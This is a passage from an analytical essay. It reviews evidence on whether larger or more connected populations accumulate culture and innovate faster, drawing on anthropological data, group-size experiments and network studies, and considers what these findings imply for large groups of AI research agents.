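Henrich and eight co-authors replied in a letter published in November, with a long appendix. They answered the fishing example by arguing that a technique can fail altogether when one part of the knowledge is missing. A hunter who forgets how to make bowstrings has a useless bow, not one that works 10% less well.

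A more important disagreement was about whom people learn from. The critics cited field studies in which hunter-gatherers had learned mainly from their parents, which would give a large population little advantage. Henrich and colleagues argued that such studies often rely on people's memories and capture only the first stage of learning. In the Congo Basin, people said they had learned from their parents, but the adults' food taboos no longer matched their parents'. Among the Khanty of Siberia, sons learned to make skis from their fathers, then experimented and borrowed other people's designs.

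They also described a field study from Tonga, where women were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. The learners' skill followed a Gumbel distribution, as Henrich had assumed. The researcher estimated the copying loss and the spread from these data, and found it quite plausible that the skill would be lost if the instructors were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and the weavers started to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

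The defenders made the stronger case about learning. The anthropologist Olivier Morin agreed with them in *Article for December* (2016), an online discussion among researchers in The Mint's Journal Club. He found their answer on specialization less convincing. They had argued that specialization and population growth are too closely linked to be treated as rival explanations. Henrich's original model had a single cause, so Morin thought it fair to test that cause against others.

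The six-to-two count also overstates the evidence against the theory. According to the letter's appendix, three of the six negative studies use the same or very similar data, and the California study includes no statistical test. This leaves perhaps three separate bodies of evidence against the theory. The defenders added favourable studies that the critics had left out, including research on languages, cities and the number of cultural habits in chimpanzee groups. But their main objection was that the negative studies had counted the wrong people.

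### Counting the people who share information

Henrich's theory is about the effective cultural population, and a census may count only a fraction of it. The hunter-gatherer studies treated nine Shoshone groups and four Paiute groups in western North America as separate populations. Yet Shoshone groups intermarried, formed alliances and met every year for rituals. The Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California used a common shell currency, and baskets and bows spread across the whole region. A small group in such a network could learn from thousands of people in other groups.

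The census figures were unreliable. Henrich and colleagues compared the source behind most of the negative studies with a careful review of historical population counts. The two sources agreed on the population of only one of 15 groups that appeared in both. The Northern Foothills Yokuts numbered 360 in one source and 3,900 in the other.

Such errors could hide a real effect. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two sets of figures is only about 0.30. It rises to about 0.65 without the Mono Lake Paiute, who are listed at 170 in one set and 7,032 in the other. Suppose the careful review is right, the errors are random and the true correlation between population and tools is 0.52, as it was among the 40 farming and herding groups. Researchers using the poorer figures would then observe a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.34. A sample of 20 groups needs a correlation of about 0.44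 to reach conventional statistical significance, so it would probably miss the effect. A sample of 85 needs only about 0.21 and might well detect it. The null results from smaller samples are therefore weak evidence against the theory, but the one from the largest sample deserves more weight.

The critics had already answered the census objection in a June review by Collard and colleagues. They pointed out that most of the population figures for hunter-gatherers came from the same kind of source as the figures for farmers, which defenders of the population hypothesis cited. They also noted that hunter-gatherers have more complex tools in harsh environments, where populations are usually smaller. Population size could explain the tools only if better figures reversed that pattern.

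The first argument exposes an inconsistency in the defence. The defenders replied that the farming sample was different because it included many islands and distinct language groups, but it also included Korea and Vietnam, whose people had traded with and learned from their neighbours for centuries. If contact with outsiders disqualifies a census count for the Shoshone, it should also disqualify one for Korea. The second argument is good evidence that population is not the main reason some hunter-gatherers have more elaborate tools than others, but it doesn't rule out population having a smaller effect alongside risk.

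If supporters accept census figures when the result is positive and invoke hidden contacts when it is negative, no result can count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring contact before anyone counts the tools. They can record who marries, trades or hunts with whom, as some have done among the Hadza of Tanzania and the Aché of Paraguay. They can also check what share of their techniques two groups have in common. The published data from Oceania are much less detailed. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, the dataset codes each society's contact with other islands only as low or high.

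Even complete records of contact would not yield a single number. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) adapts a definition from genetics. It asks how large an idealized population, in which everybody copies a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, would have to be to undergo the same amount of random change. For a population of constant size N, the answer is

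effective size = (N − 1) / variance in the number of learners each person influences

If influence is spread by chance alone, the variance is about 1 and the effective size is close to N. If all 1,000 people in a community learn from the same ten teachers, choosing among them at random, the variance is about 100 and the effective size is only 10. Effective size also depends on past population size, so a community of 1,000 that had shrunk to 10 people ten generations earlier would have an effective size of about 92. Each skill has its own effective size, because people may learn canoe-building from a few experts and cooking from almost anyone.

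This definition doesn't measure what matters in Henrich's model. Everybody in that model copies the single best person, so the formula gives an effective size of exactly 1 whatever the population. A larger population still helps, because it has more people who could be the best. The formula predicts how many different versions of a skill survive by chance. To predict how good the best version is, researchers need to know how many people produce a version and how many learners can find the best one.

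*Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) still describes the evidence as conflicting, and mentions the possibility that population size predicts more about food-producing societies than about hunter-gatherers.

### Rock art and ancient population density

For earlier periods, researchers have to infer population as well as contact. Powell, Shennan and Thomas used genetic data to estimate when each region reached the population density of Europe at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, when art and new weapons became common there. The estimated dates matched the appearance of such behaviours in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but not in much of Asia. Collard and colleagues point out that later genetic estimates removed some of these matches. The later estimates suggest that the behaviours appeared in Africa while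 its population was shrinking and in Europe when its population was unusually low.

Walker, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, asked a narrower question about how dense a population must be to sustain a tradition of rock art. They used an epidemic model in which communities pass the practice to neighbours, as people pass on a disease, and sometimes lose it when the skilled members die or the community breaks up. Below a critical density, communities lose the practice faster than they spread it, and it dies out. Above that density, a community that loses it can relearn it from others, as the Inughuit of Greenland reportedly did after losing the skill of building kayaks.

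The researchers divided the Earth's surface into hexagons about 100 km wide and the past 46,300 years into steps of 25 years. They then compared the hexagons and dates at which rock art first appeared with all the others. After exclusions, they had 119 sites and 9.8 million combinations of place and time. The median population density was about 30 people per 100 square kilometres at the sites and 15 elsewhere. A model with a threshold density fitted the data far better than one in which rock art rises in proportion to population. The researchers estimated the threshold at about 12 people per 100 square kilometres, with a plausible range of 7 to 17. Only six of the 119 sites fell below it, compared with more than 40% of the other places and times.

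The result held up in several checks. All 37 sites with the most reliable dates lay above the threshold that the researchers calculated for that group, and a second set of population estimates gave a similar threshold of about 17. However, 91 of the 119 sites are in Australia, France, Spain or Portugal, and among the other 28, the threshold model did no better than simple proportion.

A deeper problem is that both sets of population density estimates come largely from past climate, on the assumption that places with more plant growth could support more people. A mild climate might also have given people more time to paint, or attracted them to places with suitable rock. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of having more people from the effect of living somewhere better.

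The threshold model also implies sharply diminishing returns. At twice the critical density, about 29% of communities have the practice, and at four times that density 50% do. At 100 times the critical density the share is 90%, and multiplying density by another 100 raises it only to 99%. A denser population is more likely to keep an existing tradition, but in this model further increases in density add little once nearly every community has it.

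### Does population drive technology, or the reverse?

Better tools can also feed more people, but models of cultural change usually hold population size constant regardless of what people invent. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* calls this assumption questionable for inventions such as agriculture, birth control and medicine.

Reverse causation is a particular problem for the farming data because the tool counts include irrigation and food-storage equipment. A society that learns to irrigate gains new tools at once and may have more people a few generations later. Researchers would then find a large population with many tools, even if population growth contributed nothing to the invention. An island's area would be a better measure than its population because inventions can't enlarge the island much, although larger islands also have more kinds of habitat. Michael Kremer made a similar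 comparison, over a much longer period, of landmasses separated by rising seas.

Evidence from language avoids part of the problem. In one of the studies that Henrich and colleagues cite, larger Polynesian populations gained words faster and smaller ones lost them faster. Reverse causation is unlikely to explain this pattern, because a larger basic vocabulary doesn't help a population feed more people. The study also measured gains and losses separately, which is not possible with a count of tools. However, words are much easier to learn than most crafts, and a new word need not be an improvement on the one it replaces.

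Population might also matter through market size rather than copying. Jean-Baptiste André, another contributor to The Mint's Journal Club, argued that people put effort into a difficult technique only if the benefits justify it. A baker or a tailor needs enough customers, so a larger market supports more complex skills. This would produce the same correlation as Henrich's model, but the two explanations differ in their other predictions. If André is right, a small team with access to a large market should be able to maintain very complex techniques. People should also keep the most useful skills, however hard they are, which could explain why the Tasmanians kept their canoes and gave up bone points.

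### From toolkits to research

This evidence makes premise 1 plausible for food-producing societies but leaves it doubtful for hunter-gatherers. It supports premise 2 only weakly, because most of the studies compare societies at a single point in time. Laboratory tests, in which researchers set the group size, are better suited to finding causes.

These data also mostly concern how groups keep the skills they already have, which digital copying makes much easier. They provide little evidence about how quickly a group can invent something entirely new.

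They also don't provide a slope that anyone could extend to very large populations. A power law and a logarithmic curve can both fit the figures for Malekula and Hawaii exactly. But for a population 10,000 times the size of Hawaii's, the logarithmic curve predicts about 170 kinds of fishing tool and the power law about 1,200.

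## Experiments on group size

Experimenters can randomly assign people to groups of different sizes. If the larger groups end up with better tools, the reason can't be a milder climate or a richer food supply. These experiments are limited, though, because culture accumulates over generations and a laboratory session lasts an hour or two.

Researchers usually get around this with a transmission chain, in which each set of participants stands in for a generation. The first set attempts a task, the second studies the first set's results before making its own, and the third studies the second's. *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) describes an early example from 1961, in which actors exaggerated the strength of a visual illusion. The experimenters replaced the actors one at a time with real participants, and the exaggeration continued for several generations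 after the last actor had left. To test the population-size effect, researchers vary how many predecessors each newcomer can learn from.

### Experiments in which larger groups did better

Maxime Derex and colleagues published one of the first direct tests of group size in 2013. They divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to draw two tools on a computer: a simple arrowhead, and a fishing net that earned more points but was harder to make. Group membership stayed fixed. Each student played 15 times, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. After each round, players saw how the others had scored and could study one person's method. Only the groups of 8 and 16 improved the arrowhead and kept up the quality of the net, according to Kempe and Mesoudi's *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*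 (2014).

*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that an isolated player had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the last round. If players acted independently, at least one person would still be making nets in 36% of groups of two, but in 97% of groups of 16. The observed results were close to this pattern. An individual's chance of making nets was somewhat higher in larger groups, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

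The reply therefore defends the group-size effect on the net with an explanation that requires no learning, which is that a larger group is more likely to include somebody who can still do the hard task. This helps a society that keeps its skills in people's heads, but a laboratory running AI agents can get the same protection against losing a skill by saving one file.

Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues (2014) compared chains of one person per generation with chains of five. Participants either drew a symbol with complicated image-editing software or tied a difficult knot, then passed on instructions, finished products or videos to the next generation. Participants in the chains of five drew increasingly complex symbols as their instructions improved, and were more likely to preserve the knot. They could see the scores of all five predecessors and mostly copied the highest scorer,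 as Henrich's model assumes.

Kempe and Mesoudi tested whether larger groups also benefit when people combine what several others know. They gave 80 students 12 minutes each to work on a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle without seeing the finished picture. Everyone started from scratch but, after the first generation, could look at the unfinished puzzles of one or three predecessors. Over four generations, the number of connected pieces rose in the chains of three and showed no clear trend in the chains of one. Each group of three also connected a greater number of different pieces between them as the generations passed, which suggests that people were combining information from several puzzles. But there were only five chains of each kind.

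### Paper planes

Caldwell and Millen asked 300 people to fold a paper plane that would fly as far as possible. They ran 30 chains of ten people, in which participants learned from one, two or three predecessors. Each person watched for five minutes and then built for five minutes, with recent planes and their flight distances on display. Flights became significantly longer over the generations in the chains with one or two predecessors, but not in those with three. The trends in the three kinds of chain did not differ significantly, however, so the experiment doesn't establish that a third predecessor did harm.

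The experimenters suspected that participants in the largest groups had too little time to take everything in. With three predecessors, they had to replace a participant every 100 seconds to give everyone the same building time. A learner might choose one builder to watch and then lose sight of the finished plane soon after starting to fold.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, removed this problem by allowing 90 seconds for each plane. Of their 543 students, 31 worked alone and built eight planes each. The rest built one plane each in chains of eight generations, with one, two or four people per generation. They had to look at every plane from the previous generation.

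The larger groups had the two advantages that the theory says they should. Their planes varied more, and the best plane of the first generation flew further. But the planes improved most in the smallest groups:

| Condition | Participants | Change in average flight distance over eight generations |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One predecessor | 128 | +1.21 m |
| Two predecessors | 128 | +0.22 m |
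| Four predecessors | 256 | −0.23 m |

### Why the results differ

*Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, a 2020 review by Derex and Mesoudi, counted five experiments from four research groups that supported the population-size effect and cited the two paper-plane studies as exceptions. Christine Caldwell worked on both of those studies, and both used the same task, so their results may reflect the task more than group size.

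Kempe and Mesoudi suggest that extra predecessors made no difference in Caldwell and Millen's experiment because plane designs don't combine well. A piece that fits in one person's jigsaw fits in everyone's, but putting the wings of one good plane on another may ruin it. This can't be the whole explanation, because fishing nets and knots are also hard to combine, and larger groups did better with both.

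The experiments also differed in how learners saw earlier work.

| Experiment | Task | How learners saw earlier work | Did larger groups do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derex and colleagues, 2013 | Arrowheads and nets | Everyone's scores, then one method in detail | Yes |
| Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2014 | Image editing and knots | Everyone's scores, then any of the five products | Yes |
| Kempe and Mesoudi | Jigsaw puzzle | All three puzzles at once | Yes |
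| Caldwell and Millen | Paper planes | Planes and distances on display, changing quickly | No |
| Fay and colleagues | Paper planes | Every plane and its distance, one after another | No |

Learners knew the scores in both plane experiments, so ignorance of which design was best can't explain the failures. The advantage of a larger group seems to depend on learners being able to concentrate on the best example or easily combine several. This explanation fits all five experiments, but it was easy to make it fit after seeing the results, and nobody has yet varied both conditions in a single experiment.

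Task difficulty may matter too. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* suggests that some of these tasks may be easy enough for one person to solve. The students who folded planes alone improved as much as any chain, although they had eight attempts each and everyone else had one. If people can work out a good plane by themselves, having more teachers to choose from would help little.

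### The overload explanation

Fay and colleagues suspected that participants in the larger groups had more planes to remember than they could manage. People can hold about four items in working memory. By the researchers' count, each plane takes up at least three (the plane itself, how to fold it and how far it flew), so even two planes would exceed the limit. A learner who mixes up several designs can't copy the best one accurately, so having a better one to copy doesn't help.

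To test this idea, raters compared photographs of planes from successive generations and scored their similarity from 0 to 9. In every condition, learners more closely copied the planes that had flown further. Average similarity fell as groups became larger, which the researchers interpreted as less accurate copying.

Average similarity could fall even if nobody's memory was overloaded, so the fall is weaker evidence than it looks. The raters compared 1,449 pairs, exactly the number needed to compare every new plane with each plane its builder had seen. A builder who perfectly copied the best of four planes would score high on one comparison and probably low on the other three.

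Learners who could choose from four planes did not clearly favour the best one any more than learners who saw only one, which is a better sign of trouble. Larger groups also made planes with more folds, so people may have been combining designs into something too complicated to copy well.

Derex and Mesoudi object that the experiment prevented learners from choosing whom to learn from, which is what makes a larger population useful in Henrich's model. This is a fair reason not to treat the result as refuting the model. But the learners knew how far each plane had flown, and they had as long to look at the best of four planes as others had to look at their only one, so they could have ignored the other three. That they didn't benefit suggests that extra examples can hinder people even when they know which one is best.

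Much of this burden would disappear for an AI researcher. The students folded their planes from memory, and some had last seen the best one more than four minutes earlier. An agent can keep the best program open while it writes the next. Reading still takes computing time. If every agent reads every other agent's report, a thousand agents do about a million readings per round, and a million agents do about a trillion. A ranking would avoid most of this work if it puts the right results at the top.

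Judging results would still be difficult. Flight distance was an unusually reliable measure, since a plane's longest flight correlated at 0.89 with the average of its other two. Many research results are harder to repeat, and the highest of very many scores is probably due partly to luck. If true quality follows a bell curve and luck accounts for half the variance in scores, the top scorer among a million results is, on average, only about as good as the best of 2,000 results measured without error. Retesting the top-scoring results would recover much of the loss but require more experiments.

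Even an agent that remembers two improvements perfectly has to judge whether they will work together, just as a person combining two good plane designs does.

### Four people or four sessions

In these experiments, the large groups also have more total labour than the small ones. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, asked what happens when total working time is the same. Their 570 participants built virtual totem poles by discovering tools, which could become ingredients in more advanced tools. Some people worked for 25 minutes in groups of two or four and could look up one another's discoveries. Others worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days.

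Groups of four scored higher than groups of two. But one person who worked for four sessions did clearly better than four people who worked for one session each. The solo workers had more practice, didn't have to keep checking what others had found, and avoided solving the same problem four times.

The researchers measured this duplication. In groups of two, there was a 45% chance that a participant's next combination was one the partner hadn't already tried. In groups of four, the chance that nobody else had tried it was 34%. If everybody made the same number of attempts, doubling the group would therefore have produced only about 50% more new combinations. This corresponds to a parallelization exponent of about 0.6, although two group sizes are far too few to establish a curve. The true return may have been lower, because people in groups of four also spent more time checking other people's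 records.

The need for practice would be less of an obstacle for AI agents, because they can pass on working code. The experiment also included chains of four people, who passed on recipes. By the fourth session, chain members needed 8.7 minutes to rebuild the tools they had inherited, compared with 3.2 minutes for someone who had made the same tools before. Duplicated work could still be a problem for agents. Participants could see one another's discoveries but not their failures, and a shared list of failed attempts might have saved some of the wasted work. The solo workers took four sessions to get their result, so four people working at once may still be worthwhile if speed matters more than the cost of labour.

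### From sixteen students to millions of researchers

No group in these experiments had more than 16 members. Going from 2 to 16 people takes three doublings, while the ten-thousandfold increase in researchers that Shulman imagined would take about 13. The experiments also had few rounds or generations, from four in the jigsaw chains to 15 in the arrowhead game. Most participants had only minutes to learn an unfamiliar task, and they received an objective score almost at once. Many were trying to reproduce something the experimenters already knew how to make. A researcher looking for a better way to train an AI model may have no example to copy, and may not know for weeks whether a new method works at a larger scale.

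Simulations can get closer to open-ended invention. In *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits* (Suyama and Sato, 2020), groups of one, two, four or eight simulated agents wired simple logic circuits together at random. Useful circuits went into a shared pool, without copying errors, for any agent to build on. In 20 runs, an agent working alone never produced all 16 target circuits within 100,000 rounds, while groups of eight always did. Doubling the group from four to eight cut the median number of rounds from about 94,000 to about 51,000, a nearly proportional return.

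The number of new kinds of circuit grew less than proportionally with group size. Complex circuits need simpler ones as parts, and even a larger group has to wait until an agent finds those parts. The agents chose their wiring randomly and independently, an advantage that copies of one AI model might lack.

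## Why more sharing can slow discovery

When Powell, Shennan and Thomas simulated scattered groups of people, more migration between groups had the same effect as more people. This equivalence makes sense if innovation depends only on how good a teacher each learner can find, but not if people also invent by combining existing ideas. Derex and Mesoudi explain that in models with recombination, a larger population still helps, but more contact can make everyone's ideas too similar to be worth combining. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports simulations in which larger populations kept more kinds of skill, while better-connected ones became better at fewer skills.

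The difference matters for AI because a company can give its agents far more contact with each other than any human population has had. Patel imagined billions of AIs in immediate contact, which is the best arrangement only if more sharing always helps.

### Two hills

Researchers who study group search often picture the possible solutions to a problem as a landscape, where each position is a solution and its height is the solution's quality. Imagine six people in thick fog looking for the highest point in a landscape with two hills, one 60 metres high and the other 100. Three start 40 metres up the lower hill, and three start 20 metres up the higher one. They can feel which way is up, and each climbs 10 metres per round.

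If all six know one another's heights, the three on the higher hill immediately join the others, who are at 40 metres while they are at 20. Two rounds later everyone is at the top of the lower hill, where every step leads down. If the two teams can't communicate until the end of round 6, the team on the higher hill has reached 80 metres by then. The others join it, and all six reach the 100-metre summit in round 8. The table shows the average height of the six searchers.

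| Round | All six in contact | Contact after round 6 | Contact after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 8 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Full contact is better for the first three rounds, so it suits a group with a close deadline. Contact after round 2 is too early, because the team on the higher hill is still behind and leaves that hill. Separating the teams would also gain nothing if both had started on the same hill.

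Economists and psychologists call this a trade-off between exploitation (using the best solution found so far) and exploration (looking for a better one). Everyone in the fully connected group copies the best result available, which isn't an obvious mistake. The harm comes from the copying rather than the information itself, because a single searcher who knew about the lower hill but stayed on the higher one would eventually have led the whole group to the summit.

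### Simulations and experiments with people

Lazer and Friedman (2007) found the same pattern in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, using simulated searchers on rugged landscapes, which have many peaks of different heights. Each searcher copied a neighbour who was doing better, or tried a small change if no neighbour was. Groups in which everyone saw everyone improved faster at first, but groups in which each searcher saw only a few neighbours found better solutions in the long run.

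In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had participants search along a line for the position with the highest payoff. Participants could see their neighbours' choices. According to a review by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, densely connected groups did best when the payoff landscape had a single smooth peak, but groups with fewer or more local connections did better on more rugged landscapes.

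Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite in *Collaborative learning in networks*. Groups of 16 people spent 15 rounds looking for the most rewarding spot on a map. Each person saw the choices and payoffs of three others, with the links arranged in one of eight ways. People were 2.2 steps apart on average in the most efficient network and 3.9 in the least efficient. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on rugged landscapes.

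This result is weaker evidence for full communication than it may seem. Even in the most efficient network, each person saw only three of the 15 others, so the experiment compared sparse networks that spread information at different speeds. Participants also copied their neighbours only partially and with errors, and Mason and Watts thought this preserved enough variety for fast spread to be useful.

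Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced both results in one simulation by changing how people learn. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, efficient networks do better when people follow the most common solution, and less efficient networks do better when people copy the best one. This is likely because an early leader's solution can't spread through a group that follows the majority until several people have already adopted it.

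This finding is a problem for Henrich's rule that everyone copies the single best person, because on a rugged landscape that rule makes full contact most likely to end the search early. Showing every agent a ranking of all results would combine that rule with full contact.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports the results of 16 data science competitions. In every one, the best solution from groups with inefficient networks, which spread information more slowly, was better than the best from groups with efficient networks. This result deserves more weight here than Mason and Watts's because data science is more like AI research than searching for spots on a map is.

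The effect of sharing may also differ between collecting facts and explaining them. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave 16-person groups a complex problem and varied how tightly clustered their networks were, meaning how often a person's contacts were also connected to each other. People in tightly clustered networks gathered more diverse information but came up with less diverse theories. A laboratory might therefore want its agents to share data widely but interpret it separately.

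Sharing can reduce exploration even when nobody copies a bad solution. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) models people who can learn from their neighbours' successes. In the model, these people run fewer experiments of their own, so the group learns less as the network becomes denser. They are best off at an intermediate density, where people still experiment enough and successes spread widely enough. This problem may be less serious for AI agents, because a company can assign them experiments, whereas people experiment only if they expect to benefit.

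### When discoveries have to be combined

Inventors often can't jump to a distant solution, as someone stuck on a low hill on a map always can, because each invention depends on earlier ones. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, designed a game with this kind of dependence. They asked 144 students, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time.

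The players started with six ingredients, which allowed 56 mixtures. Two of these produced new ingredients, A1 and B1, each of which opened its own line of discoveries. Mixtures made with A1 scored better than anything available at the start, so a player who had found it had little reason to look for B1. But players could get beyond the third ingredient in either line only by combining A3 with B3.

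In half of the groups, all six players saw one another's results after each of 72 trials. The other groups worked as three separate pairs for the first 36 trials. After that, individual players occasionally visited another pair for three trials and then returned to their own.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
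| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

If the contact pattern made no difference, a split as lopsided as seven to none would occur in about one in 200 experiments like this. All seven groups that found both ingredients then combined them.

The fully connected groups scored higher at first, but on average they stopped finding better mixtures after 35 trials, halfway through the game. Success in one line apparently prevented success in the other. Six groups found A3, four found B3, and none found both. If the discoveries were unrelated, the chance of no overlap would be only about 3%.

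Separation did not always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had followed the same line. This would be expected by chance, because three pairs choosing at random between two lines all make the same choice a quarter of the time. With ten separate teams, the chance of all choosing the same line would fall to one in 512. A few isolated teams are therefore enough to cover two lines of work, as long as their choices are independent.

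Derex and Boyd chose a task that rewards recombination, so their experiment shows what happens if research rewards it too, but does not test whether research does. There is some evidence that it does. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) cites an analysis of 17.9 million academic papers, which found that papers drawing on unusual combinations of earlier work were more likely to have a high impact.

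### How many separate groups

The game also left out one of the main costs of separation, since players could easily learn any mixture they saw and never lost it. Derex and colleagues added this cost in a simulation of 600 people divided into 1, 5, 10 or 60 equal groups. Techniques formed a branching tree in which each one made two more complex ones possible. Learners sometimes mistakenly acquired a simpler version of what they saw, and people occasionally visited other groups.

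The simulation also varied how much invention depends on recombination. To build on a technique of complexity C, a person had to know at least C^r different techniques. When r = 1, knowing a single line of work is always enough, but when r is larger, a person also needs techniques from other lines.

| r | Techniques needed to build on one of complexity 5 | Best of the four arrangements |
|---|---|---|
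| 1 | 5 | One group of 600 |
| 1.3 | 8 | 5 groups of 120 |
| 1.6 | 13 | 10 groups of 60 |

Sixty groups of ten people never did best, because such small groups kept losing their most complex techniques. Too much travel between groups also removed the benefit of separating them. With ten groups and r = 1.6, increasing the chance of a visit from 1% to 10% per time step made the groups' knowledge more alike and lowered the complexity they reached.

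Small groups would be less of a disadvantage for AI agents than for people, because agents can store their techniques exactly. Copying errors also sometimes helped the undivided population at r = 1.3 by moving learners onto new lines of work. Agents that copy exactly lose this source of variety. Both differences make separation more attractive for AI agents than for people, though it would still slow the spread of good results.

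How much sharing is best depends on the whole task as well as on the amount of recombination. The models and experiments point to five features:

| Feature | More sharing helps when | Less sharing helps when |
|---|---|---|
| Possible solutions | Small steps lead to the best one | Small steps often lead to a dead end |
| Changing course | Anyone can try a distant option at any time | Early choices make other options unattractive |
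| Source of progress | People refine one line of work | People combine separate lines |
| Deadline | The group needs a good result soon | The group can wait for a better one |
| Rule for copying | People follow the majority | Everyone copies the current best |

Derex and Mesoudi suggest that dense contact might also be essential for skills that are hard to learn, because people may need several teachers and many attempts. When results are unreliable, people may need to see a new method succeed in several places before they trust it. The first reason hardly applies to working code, but the second applies to AI research because a single good score may be luck.

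Other models also have an intermediate optimum, but only by some measures. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links always raised the highest level of development the population reached and lowered the number of traits it invented. The group's average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of links.

### When scientists lost contact

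The First World War is a test case for too little contact between scientists. It separated those in the Allied countries from those in Germany and the other Central powers, and a boycott of scientists from the Central powers continued for years after the fighting ended. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that after 1914, scientists cited recent work from abroad less often, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less similar.

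The economists compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own side. Both groups lived through the war, so the comparison removes much of the effect of its general disruption. The scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that led to Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific words, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

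The loss was larger when the missing research was better. Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. Contact therefore seems valuable mainly because it gives people access to a few exceptional results. This makes a good contact pattern harder to design, because exceptional results are also the most likely to draw everybody into the same line of work.

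These findings are consistent with those of Derex and Boyd. Before 1914, national research communities had their own institutions and traditions but exchanged results regularly, so they resembled partly connected groups more than a single fully connected one. The war moved them towards isolation. The study measured the harm this did in the following years, and it wasn't designed to detect a later benefit from research traditions that had diverged.

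### Contact between AI agents

An early experiment used language models to repeat the comparison between full and partial contact. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) had six copies of GPT-3.5 play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. The game has 720 items. Each copy started with air, earth, fire and water and had 200 attempts.

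In one condition, every agent saw the successful and failed combinations of all the others. In the other, the agents worked in pairs and sometimes visited another pair for 50 steps. The changing pairs made more items, but only after the researchers added a mechanism that instantly gave each agent everything its current neighbours had made. Without it, the two conditions did not differ, because the agents were slow to use what they saw.

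This result is weak evidence about current AI, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and, on its own, explored the game no better than a program that combined items at random. Simple programs without any language ability also did better in changing pairs, which suggests that the structure of the game produced the effect. The role of copying is more likely to carry over, because the contact pattern mattered only when agents could copy one another's discoveries immediately and completely, which improvements in AI systems make easier.

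*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated Mason and Watts's map search with a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Sixteen agents played on each of the eight original networks and 60 landscapes. With the standard instructions, shorter paths between agents made no significant difference. The agents tended to make their first choice at the centre of the map, so they had nearly the same information to pass on at the start.

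The researchers then added one sentence telling each agent to choose its first position at random. Groups with shorter paths now earned significantly more, as human groups had. But adding the sentence raised the average payoff by more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. Agents gain little from fast communication when they have all tried the same thing, so varying their first attempts may help more than improving their network.

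The agents' copying also depended more on their neighbours' positions than on how well those neighbours were doing, a weakness that a better network wouldn't fix. Two simpler search programs, which used statistics to estimate the payoff of untried positions, outperformed the agents with the same information.

Other recent studies reach different conclusions about how densely connected a group should be. A 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, which Hemmatian and colleagues review, found that moderately sparse networks of language models worked best. But a simulation in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) shows that full connection can be best if agents do more than copy. Highly connected groups did best when their members mainly worked together to find solutions that none would have found alone. Groups whose members only copied better performers often did worse than problem-solvers working independently.

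Groups can also switch between modes. In the same simulation, fully connected groups did well if they collaborated for at least one round before copying, because they then had better solutions to spread. He and colleagues cite a related finding by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer that intermittent communication can outperform constant communication, because the breaks restore independent exploration.

Instant and complete communication therefore does not always help AI researchers. But engineers can choose which AI researchers communicate and when, whereas geography, language and war largely determined this for human populations. A laboratory could start with separate teams, pool their results later and then separate the teams again. It could also share failures from the beginning but hold back successes until each team had developed its own approach. Sharing failures would avoid duplicated work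 without drawing every team towards the current best approach.

The laboratory would still have to decide when to pool results. In the two-hills example, contact after round 2 fails because the teams compare only their current heights. By then one team has reached its summit, while the other is still gaining 10 metres per round. A manager who also looked at the rate of improvement would keep the second team going.

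Separating teams can't create variety if they are copies of one model and share the same habits. Suppose a field has two promising lines of work and each of ten isolated teams has a 90% chance of choosing the first. The chance that all ten choose it is about 35%, compared with about 0.1% if each team were equally likely to choose either. To cover both lines reliably, the laboratory would have to assign some teams to the second, which it can do only if someone already knows that line exists.

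## How research output responds to more researchers

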